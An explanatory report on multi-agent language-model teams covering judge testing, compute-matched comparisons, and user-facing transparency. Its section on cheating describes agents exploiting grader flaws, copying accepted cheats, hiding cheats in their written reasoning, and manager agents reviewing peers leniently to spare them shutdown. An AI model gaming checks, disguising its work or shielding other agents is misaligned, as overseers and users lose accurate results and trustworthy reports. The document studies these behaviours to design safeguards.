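A judge's result on a public test is a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular team. In Norman and colleagues' rankings, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. A developer should test the judge on questions like those the users will ask, with answers from the agents it will judge.

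The most informative questions are those where the agents disagree and at least one is right, because the judge's choice can change the result only on these questions. If a judge picks a correct candidate on 80 percent of 200 such questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If only 30 percent of questions qualify, the developer needs to collect nearly 700 to find 200. The developer can also use questions that every agent gets wrong to measure how often the judge approves a shared mistake when it could abstain.

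When there is no answer key, people have to label the candidates, and they should do it before seeing the judge's verdict. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), reviewers agreed with the judge 92.9 percent of the time when they worked blind and 96.3 percent after seeing its rulings. Some reviewers may have noticed their own mistakes and others may have deferred to the judge, but a developer can't tell which happened.

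How well people agree with one another also matters. Three experts who scored research ideas in *InsightPro* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59. A developer who knew only the second figure might reject a judge that matches the experts about as well as they match each other. The result can also depend on which people are chosen, so *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares the same judge's scores separately with experts' scores and crowdworkers' scores.

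Simple agreement can make a useless judge look good. If 80 percent of candidates are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the labels 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For this judge, chance agreement is also 80 percent, so κ is 0. A perfect judge gets 1. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time but had a κ of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of the gap between the two figures, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties. With two equally common labels and no ties, 84.9 percent agreement would give a κ of about 0.70.

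The developer can then run the tests for individual biases on the same candidates by swapping their order, padding them, and changing their tone or the names attached to them. The developer can also plant errors in some copies, as long as the test includes clean copies too, as Zubeldia and colleagues' does, because otherwise a judge that objects to everything would appear to find every error.

The developer has to decide when the judge should abstain. One rule is to accept a verdict only if a second judge agrees and the verdict stays the same when the order of the answers is reversed. A stricter rule will usually make the accepted answers more accurate but leave more questions unanswered, so the developer should record both the accuracy and the share of questions left unanswered. The developer should choose the rule using half of the test questions and check it on the other half, because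 a rule chosen to fit particular questions will look better on them than it does in use. A new version of any agent can introduce mistakes that the test did not cover, so the developer should repeat the test whenever an agent changes.

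## Does a team do better than one agent with the same budget?

Even a team with a reliable judge may do no better than one agent that uses the same number of tokens. The single agent could use them to reason for longer, check its work, or answer several times and choose the most common answer. In controlled comparisons, teams have done far better than one agent on some tasks and far worse on others, with almost no difference on average.

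### What has to be equal

If five agents each attempt a question once and a single agent also attempts it once, the team uses five times as much computation, so any difference in scores reflects that as well as the teamwork. Anthropic's comparison of its team of research agents with a single agent has this problem. Similarly, if only the team can run code, its higher score may just show that running code helps.

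Unequal prompts are easier to overlook. A developer may spend weeks on a team's instructions and give the single agent one line. In the AG2 experiment on math problems, better instructions alone helped about as much as a new team structure did.

Researchers must also decide which tokens count toward the budget. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised a team for sending the same prompt to several agents, so Yang and Shi matched only the tokens written, including hidden reasoning. Someone who pays for both kinds of token might prefer to compare a team and a single agent at equal cost.

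It is often impossible to give a team and a single agent exactly the same amount of computation, and *PACE* (2026) gives a sensible rule for such cases. The single agent should get at least as much computation as the team if the aim is to show that the team does better, and no more than the team if the aim is to show that it does no better.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compares single agents with teams that have the same budget of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several facts. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that reads another agent's notes on five documents therefore cannot have more information about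 the answer than an agent that reads all five. The argument holds only if the single agent makes perfect use of its context window. A real model may overlook something in a very long text, and then a team could still do better.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, as single agents and in the four types of team: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout. Early versions of the paper covered 180 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark, and the newest covers 260.

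| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
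| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The gain on financial analysis was 80.8 percent in relative terms, or 28 percentage points. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, where independent teams scored 17.0 percent, 70 percent lower than a single agent's score. Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3 percent.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the task can be divided. On a question about a merger, one agent in a team could study the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent searched these one after another and covered each less thoroughly. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only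 the third job was necessary, and the agents' messages used tokens they needed for reasoning.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading run records, not from an experiment that made the same task more or less divisible. The researchers also gave each benchmark a complexity score and proposed that teams do worse than a single agent when the score is above about 0.40. But Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so the score does not separate the two cases.

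The independent teams were also unusually weak because software joined the three agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their losses are therefore not evidence against teams that use a majority vote or a judge.

The budgets were also probably unequal. Kim and colleagues report matching them at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but by their figures, single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralized teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often overall, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. By the rule in *PACE*, this makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so. The gain on financial analysis is large enough that some of it probably comes from dividing the work, but a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap.

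Pairs of coding agents may lose more than the table suggests. The computer scientist Diyi Yang reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

### Tools and error amplification

The study also concludes that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. The proposed cause is that splitting the budget leaves each agent too few tokens to use a complicated set of tools well. The evidence that more tools hurt teams is weak. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), while centralized teams did 19 percent worse on Terminal-Bench, which has only two. The statistical result behind the claim is a negative coefficient on the number of tools multiplied by an efficiency score. Since single agents have the highest efficiency, that coefficient by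 itself suggests that their advantage shrinks as tools are added.

The study's most striking figures concern error amplification, which Kim and colleagues measure in two ways. The task-level measure is simple:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

Independent teams failed 63.0 percent of the time, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4 percent. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

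The trace-level measure uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Its value is 1 for a single agent, 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. The proposed explanation is that an orchestrator checks its agents' work before combining it, whereas an independent team passes every mistake into the result. In support of this, centralized teams forgot an established fact in 8.3 percent of cases and independent teams in 24.1 percent.

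A value of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. It is also unclear what the number represents, because independent agents do not coordinate and the study records no coordination failures for them. Trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams.

### The 45 percent threshold

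The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The proposed cause is that a capable agent leaves few mistakes for a team to correct, while coordination costs as much as before. The threshold comes from an equation that predicts success rates. In this equation, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × single agent's success rate

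where the success rate is in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero at 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 percent.

The threshold's exact position is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number is also uncertain, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble one another. When the researchers allowed for this, the second number was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call the threshold their best-supported finding, because another term in the equation, the single agent's success rate by itself, stayed significant. But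 that term is positive, so it shows that every arrangement does better on tasks where a single agent does well, not that teams stop helping.

In a further check, 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark fit the same pattern, in which the best team beat the single agent if the single agent scored below 45 percent, and not otherwise. But each combination used only 20 tasks, and in five of the 15 the team and the single agent differed by only one task.

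Chance can also create this pattern. Suppose an agent and a team would both succeed 40 percent of the time in the long run, and the team scores 40 percent in a test. The team seems to gain 10 points if the agent is unlucky and scores 30 percent, and to lose 10 if the agent is lucky and scores 50. Yang and Shi prove that when gains are plotted against the same baseline scores used to calculate them, this effect can produce a downward slope even if the agent's ability makes no difference to the gain.

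The same gain in percentage points can also remove different shares of the failures. Going from 90 to 95 percent success halves them, while going from 45 to 50 percent removes about a tenth. *PACE* therefore recommends measures that do not depend on the starting level, such as the ratio of the odds of success.

### What the equation can predict

To test the equation, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. This gave a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where

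R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean the equation did no better than guessing the average. At 0.373, the typical error is only about 21 percent smaller than with that guess. A much simpler equation, which uses the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so all the measurements of coordination together added almost nothing.

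The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data. A developer with a similar task and model could use the equation to decide what to try first, but could not rely on it to predict the success rate on a new kind of task.

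The equation also predicted poorly for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best on web research, with a score of 56.0 percent. The hybrid teams scored 39 to 44 percent, and a centralized or decentralized team did better with each model.

### Teams that serve customers

In all six benchmarks, the agents work without a user. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent threshold in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A model played the customer, and the agents had to follow a written company policy. In the centralized team, an orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a third agent advised on the policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

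The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. The average loss was about 28 percentage points. In two combinations, the single agent was clearly below 45 percent, so the threshold predicts a gain:

| Telecom customers | One agent | Team | Change with no token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | −10.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | +0.7 points |

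With no limit, the Gemini team drew level but used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

The team ran out of tokens in 34 percent of conversations, and these accounted for most of the loss. The orchestrator had to plan before each step the database agent took, and it could not divide the work in advance because customers revealed what they wanted bit by bit. The team was supposed to prevent improper changes to customers' records, but these fell only from 55 to 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

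The team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent followed exactly only 25 percent of the orders it received to change records. Yang and Shi had planned to fix the team and repeat the experiment if this figure was below 90 percent. They built a fix that raised it to 72 percent in a very small trial, but did not repeat the full experiment.

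The experiment also included a single agent that planned and reviewed each step much as the team did, with the same token limit. Using the Gemini model with telecom customers, this agent scored 36.0 percent, slightly above the ordinary single agent and three times the team's score. The team's lower score therefore came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions, not from the extra planning. The experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

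The result also depends somewhat on which model simulates the customer. When a different model played that role, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team.

There is no good evidence that the 45 percent threshold holds for the models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3.0 models fit it loosely. As single agents they scored 34 to 45 percent on web research, and the best team scored 3 to 14 points higher. But none scored above 45 percent alone, so these results don't test whether teams stop helping above that level. Yang and Shi used small and mid-sized models, and neither study included the flagship models of late 2026. The flagship models probably score above 45 percent on many older tests, but that alone would not show that a team is useless.

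### A theory of when teams gain

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out mathematically when a team should beat one agent on the same budget. Their theory accounts for three limits on teams. An agent can read only as many messages as fit in its context window, messages lose information, and similar agents tend to make the same mistakes.

The first limit rarely matters for small teams now, because a context window of a million tokens holds 500 messages of 2,000 tokens each. If all the messages fit, one agent that reads them can do at least as well as any chain of intermediaries. Larger teams need layers, in which small groups vote and each group passes its result to the next layer.

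The theory covers yes-or-no questions and scores a system by how far its accuracy is above chance. A coin flip scores 0, a perfect system scores 1, and 60 percent accuracy scores 0.2. A single agent's score is proportional to its budget raised to a power β. If β is 0.2, doubling the budget multiplies the score by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

In a team that votes in groups of five, each layer multiplies a small score by

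α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.875)

Here γ is the reliability of the messages, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The number 1.875 is the improvement from a vote among five independent agents that are each only slightly better than chance. If ρ is 1, the agents always fail together and the vote adds nothing. If α is 1 or less, adding layers moves the team's accuracy towards chance.

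If α is above 1, the team's score grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power s, where s = log α ÷ log 5. The central condition is then

s > β

In other words, using extra budget for more agents must improve the team faster than using it for more thinking improves a single agent. The table assumes β is 0.2 and uses the error correlations Chen measured for three different models (0.42) and for repeated answers from one model (0.80). The message reliabilities are invented.

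| ρ | γ | α | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.22 | The team wins if the budget is large enough |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.07 | One agent is better |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | Below 0 | More layers make the team worse |

The budget has to be large in the first case because the team must also use part of it for messages. Liu and colleagues prove that s cannot exceed 0.5 when agents pass on only a yes or no and each group takes a majority vote. If doubling a single agent's budget multiplies its score by 1.41 or more, such a team cannot overtake that agent by adding more agents.

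The condition applies only while scores are low, since no score can rise above 1. Liu and colleagues tested their formulas in simulations built on the same assumptions, not with language models. The basic theory also doesn't cover a judge that reads the agents' arguments. Such a judge might do better than a vote, but it would need longer messages, which would use more of the budget.

### The cost of one question

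Suppose the question and instructions take 1,000 tokens. An agent writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token argument for its answer. In the discussion, each of five agents reads the question and all five arguments, then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a revised 500-token argument. The judge reads the question and all ten arguments, then writes 2,500 tokens. Reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5. Agents in the same round work at the same time.

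| | One agent | Five with a vote | Five with discussion and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1,000 | 5,000 | 28,500 |
| Tokens written | 4,500 | 22,500 | 37,500 |
| Total | 5,500 | 27,500 | 66,000 |
| Compared with one agent | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Price | 2.4 cents | 11.8 cents | 21.6 cents |
| Tokens written one after another | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,500 |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how long an answer takes. The vote takes about as long as one agent, while the discussion and judge roughly double the time. The ratios of 5 and 12 are close to what Ji and colleagues measured for the vote and the open committee on medical questions.

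The team with a judge uses as many tokens as twelve separate attempts by one agent and costs as much as about nine. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote among nine to twelve answers from one agent, or with one agent that reasons for much longer. Removing the discussion but keeping the judge would cut the total to 33,500 tokens and the price to 13.4 cents.

On Ji and colleagues' questions, the vote was 1.18 percentage points more accurate than one agent, and the open committee was 2.32 points more accurate. If the gains were the same at these prices, each additional correct answer would cost about $8 with either kind of team. That would be cheap for a decision about a patient's treatment but expensive for most everyday questions.

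## What happens when agents in the team cheat?

An agent can get its work accepted by breaking the rules of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This differs from the honest errors described in earlier sections, such as misreading a question or adopting other agents' answer because they sounded sure. Reward hacking matters more in a team than in a single agent, because the judge may select the result and other agents may copy it.

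### Why a judge creates an incentive

If an agent's work counts only when the judge accepts it, the agent gains by producing whatever the judge accepts, which may not be good work. The judges in Iyengar's experiment accepted 50.7 percent of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. With such a judge, an agent that cannot solve a problem gets nothing for admitting it, but would succeed about half the time by submitting a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with this judge would therefore teach agents to bluff when they cannot solve a problem, as well as teaching them mathematics.

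Cheating can do more harm when the team chooses among several candidate answers. Suppose seven honest agents each pass the judge's check 20 percent of the time, an eighth always passes by cheating, and the team reports one of the accepted answers at random. The team then reports the cheater's answer 52 percent of the time, although it is only one of eight candidates.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this incentive using an automated grader instead of a judge. They trained four open models on documents that described how the grader worked, including its weaknesses, and then rewarded them when their solutions to hard programming tasks passed it. A stricter grader checked the same solutions but did not affect the reward. During training, all four models began to pass the first grader more often than the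 strict one, mostly by exploiting the weaknesses. In another version, where the instructions described the weaknesses and prohibited their use, the models started cheating later and did it less, but they still cheated.

The researchers then showed accepted programs from two of these trained agents to 14 other models without this training. After seeing ten examples from one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 percent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Orchestrators sometimes favored the cheating agents when assigning tasks, and cheats could remain after a team combined candidate programs or chose among them. Examples from these agents led other models to cheat unusually often because the researchers had first given the agents documents about the grader. Agents that received the same rewards without those documents passed on almost no cheating.

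### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Nobody had planned for cheating in a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*. In the experiment, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. They could use a public message board and send one another private messages. When an automated grader accepted a proof, the system added it to a library that every agent could read. The agents' instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, only the grader enforced that rule.

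In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. That agent's accepted submissions entered the library, other agents copied the method, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted submissions for all 34 remaining problems. If none of those 34 was genuine, the agents had solved only 52 percent of the problems when the system reported 100 percent.

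The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

Only 14 percent of the agents cheated, but most of the others didn't know about the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 used it and 24 objected. Some of those that hesitated had seen invalid proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff. Agents were also under pressure to cheat because a problem left the pool once the grader had accepted a solution. An agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to an agent that cheated with a fraction of the effort.

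The agents that objected to the cheating warned their peers, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. None of this ended the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the reports as they arrived and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

Parts of this setting resemble current products. Google's /teamwork command can use the proof checker Lean, and its /swarm command gives agents a shared message board. The flaw was in the grading software around Lean, so a team that relies on a proof checker also needs to test the software that connects it to the agents. But few deployed teams have a hundred agents competing for credit, and that competition was one reason agents switched to cheating. The experiment was also a single run with one model, so its percentages are a poor guide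 to how often other teams would cheat.

### An accepted shortcut in the record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the same kind of imitation under much tighter control. The Harvard preprint reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Every agent received a programming problem, and in nearly every case one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program could not pass them all. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and prohibited trying to get around the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this prohibition to pass the faulty test.

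In the main team experiment, groups of 4 or 16 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked for three rounds. After each round, software added all the agents' programs to a shared record and labelled each one accepted or rejected, based only on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

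These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the example. The agents that saw a cheat were working on problems that had already led a teammate to cheat, and some problems may be more tempting than others. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by placing a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
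| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example therefore raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, which is still a very large effect.

Team agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of them cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone. For this model, Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. When this sentence was added to the instructions for single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the team's instructions, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

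Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 96 percent without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. A judge that makes almost no mistakes can therefore still leave a bad example for the next agent. Labeling a cheat as accepted signals that cheating is allowed, but the program itself also shows agents how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

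That feature of the tasks is the main reason not to expect such rates in ordinary use. Some tests in real projects are wrong, but most can be passed honestly. Vaid also supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. The shared record is more realistic, since coding agents often read a repository that contains their teammates' accepted work, as the agents at Thoughtworks did.

Imitation also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, the share that cheated again was 70 percent among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the share was 39 percent.

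A separate experiment found a much smaller effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents programming tasks that contained a faulty test. A scripted teammate then wrote that it had cheated, wrote that it had left the test failing and reported it, or wrote nothing. The agents cheated 66.2 percent of the time when the teammate said it had cheated, 55.7 percent when it said it had reported the failing test, and 62.9 percent when it wrote nothing.

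The averages are close partly because four of the seven models either never cheated or nearly always did, whichever message they read. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the four, cheated 98.3 percent of the time after the admission and 45.0 percent after the honest message. These agents also read only a short message about a different task, while Vaid's agents could open a working program that the system had accepted, so a team's record of accepted work probably needs more protection than its chat.

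### Does good behavior carry over to a group?

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that training each model to behave well is necessary but not enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on, and only the ten come home with a catch. If nothing penalises the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time. People have laws and reputations that make restraint less of a disadvantage, but agents mostly lack them. According to the essay, good models may fail to produce a good group, both because they can interact in ways that nobody could predict from testing them individually and because some of the agents they meet will not be well behaved.

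The agents that gave up on honest proofs in Google DeepMind's experiment fit the story of the boats closely. A developer who chooses every agent in a team can avoid badly trained ones, so the essay's worry about strangers applies more to open markets than to a team with a judge. Its worry about how agents interact still applies to such a team. Anthropic asked a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and an organisation of agents using the same model how a bank could make more money from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory, and scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The organisation scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

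*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) attributes much of this kind of gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. The gap was not consistently smaller for more capable models.

One reply to Bariach and Law is that agents in a group can also police one another by checking each other's work and reporting cheating. There is decent evidence that they sometimes do. Most of the DeepMind agents that knew about the flaw objected to it. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the two Claude models reported the cheating teammate in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports. The other five models did so in at most 20 percent, so how often a team reports cheating depends heavily on which models it contains.

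Warnings from peers also worked if they came before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20 percent of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat. The share was 82 percent when the record had already labelled the same cheat as accepted before the warning.

Mutual checking has other weaknesses. Jones found that asking agents to criticise one another's work did not reliably make the team behave as a single agent would, but giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system did. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that a manager agent may judge another agent's work too leniently if a bad review could lead to that agent's shutdown. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that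 the experiment's design caused some of this effect. Either way, developers have little reason to tell a judge what will happen to the agents it reviews.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection is evidence that the judge can check for itself. Vaid recommends that a system label a program as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The strict grader that Hu and colleagues kept out of training had a similar purpose. An agent's own account of its work is much weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues compared cheating programs with the reasoning written alongside them and found that the reasoning hid or disguised the cheat about 30 percent of the time for two models and nearly always for the other two. Having an agent review the code meant fewer cheats reached the user, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

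The judge also needs a different reward from the workers. If a developer trains them together and rewards everyone when the judge accepts an answer, the judge earns the most by accepting everything. The developer can instead score the judge on questions with known answers. Suppose it gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses L points for accepting a wrong one and gets 0 for rejecting either. It should then accept an answer only if

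P(answer is right) > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and with L = 4 it is 80 percent. A higher penalty makes the judge more careful, but also more likely to reject correct work. The workers' reward should likewise depend on checks that the judge does not control. An agent that honestly reports that a task is impossible should receive some credit, or it will do better by bluffing.

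Limiting permissions reduces the damage if an agent cheats anyway. Workers should not be able to change the tests, the grader or the record of accepted work. The software can hide unchecked and rejected candidates from other workers, though Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. Starting a fresh agent for each task may also help, since an earlier accepted cheat made little difference when agents passed only notes to the next agent.

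A person will still need to review some cases, such as when an agent reports a teammate whose work the judge has accepted, or when a hidden test contradicts a visible one. The reports in the DeepMind experiment were of little use because nobody was reading them, and even someone who checked every half hour could have been too late. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes more generally that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A system can allow for the delay by automatically withholding a disputed answer from both the user and the other agents until someone has reviewed it.

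An agent that competes for credit could use that power to delay a rival's honest work by disputing it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents can report one another, a separate judge compares the accused agent's recent actions with the written rules, and an offender may face a ban. A similar judge could dismiss the weakest complaints before they reach a person.

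## Can a user see how the answer was reached?

When the judge gives thiamine as its answer for the confused patient, the doctor may want to know what each agent said, what evidence it used, why the judge chose this answer, and how much the agents still disagreed. A product can show one of these without the others. For example, a report can cite a source for every claim without showing that half the agents drew the opposite conclusion from the same sources, and a vote count shows how much the agents disagreed but not why.

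### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose the judge wrongly picks lorazepam. The doctor receives one fluent paragraph, which would read the same whether the agents had split five to three or all agreed. But the split is evidence of how reliable the answer is. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, answers with three of four votes were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

The doctor also doesn't see the best argument against the answer. Three agents noticed that alcohol withdrawal does not explain the abnormal eye movements, and a doctor who read that could re-examine the patient's eyes within a minute.

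Synthesis can keep more of the losing arguments, but it can also obscure them. A combined answer might recommend both drugs, which could be reasonable treatment, without mentioning that the agents disagreed about the diagnosis.

Showing all eight arguments isn't a good solution either, because the user would have to do the judge's work, and many people ask a team because they can't do it themselves. A weak minority view may also look as respectable as a strong one when shown side by side. For most users, the answer, the vote count and the best objection would probably be enough, with the rest available on request.

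### What products disclose

xAI discloses very little about its Grok 4.20 teams. According to xAI's guide, a developer receives the final response and the leader agent's tool calls. The other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs come back only if the developer asks for them, and then only in encrypted form, for use in follow-up questions. The response also reports how many tokens and tool calls the request used, so the developer can see how much the hidden work cost but not what it produced. xAI explains that this keeps the default response clean. That is a reason to leave the material out by default, but not to encrypt it. Keeping competitors from training on it may be another reason, though xAI doesn't mention one. As of June 2026 the feature was still in beta, and xAI warned that the interface might change.

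OpenAI discloses much more. In its multi-agent sessions, a main agent delegates tasks to subagents, up to six at a time by default, and combines their results. Meanwhile, the developer receives a stream of events, such as the main agent creating a subagent or sending it a message. The events can omit the text of messages, and OpenAI warns that the stream is not a full transcript. Developers can also easily misread a completed "wait", which does not mean that the subagent finished its task. The saved record is better because it includes each subagent's history and lets the developer look up which agent ran a particular command.

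Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps a separate thread for each agent, with its own conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, the coordinating agent reports activity in a primary thread. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says developers can trace "which agent did what, in what order, and why". A log can show what the agents did and in what order, but its only evidence of why is what the agents wrote.

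According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agent in charge can also write a program that runs many agents and combines their results. This could make the final choice easier to explain. Anyone who can read the program can see exactly how it chose the answer if it counts votes, but has to rely on an agent's account again if the program uses another agent to judge the candidates.

A user who can open the message board in Google's /swarm can see what the agents told one another, but not what they considered and left out.

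Neither xAI's guide nor OpenAI's describes a vote count or a list of dissenting answers. A developer who wants either has to ask for it, for example by instructing the main agent to list conflicting findings. These services are for developers, so a doctor using a hospital app built on one of them sees only what the app's developer chose to display.

### Why a full log is not an explanation

The most obvious problem is that the log can be too long to read. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents spent three hours in Minecraft with the single goal of building a thriving civilisation. They sent about 5,900 messages, which would take about 25 hours to read at 15 seconds each. A small team's log can be long too. The five agents and judge in the earlier cost example wrote 37,500 tokens, or roughly 28,000 words, to answer one question. A model can summarise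 such a log, but then the user is again relying on a model to choose what to leave out.

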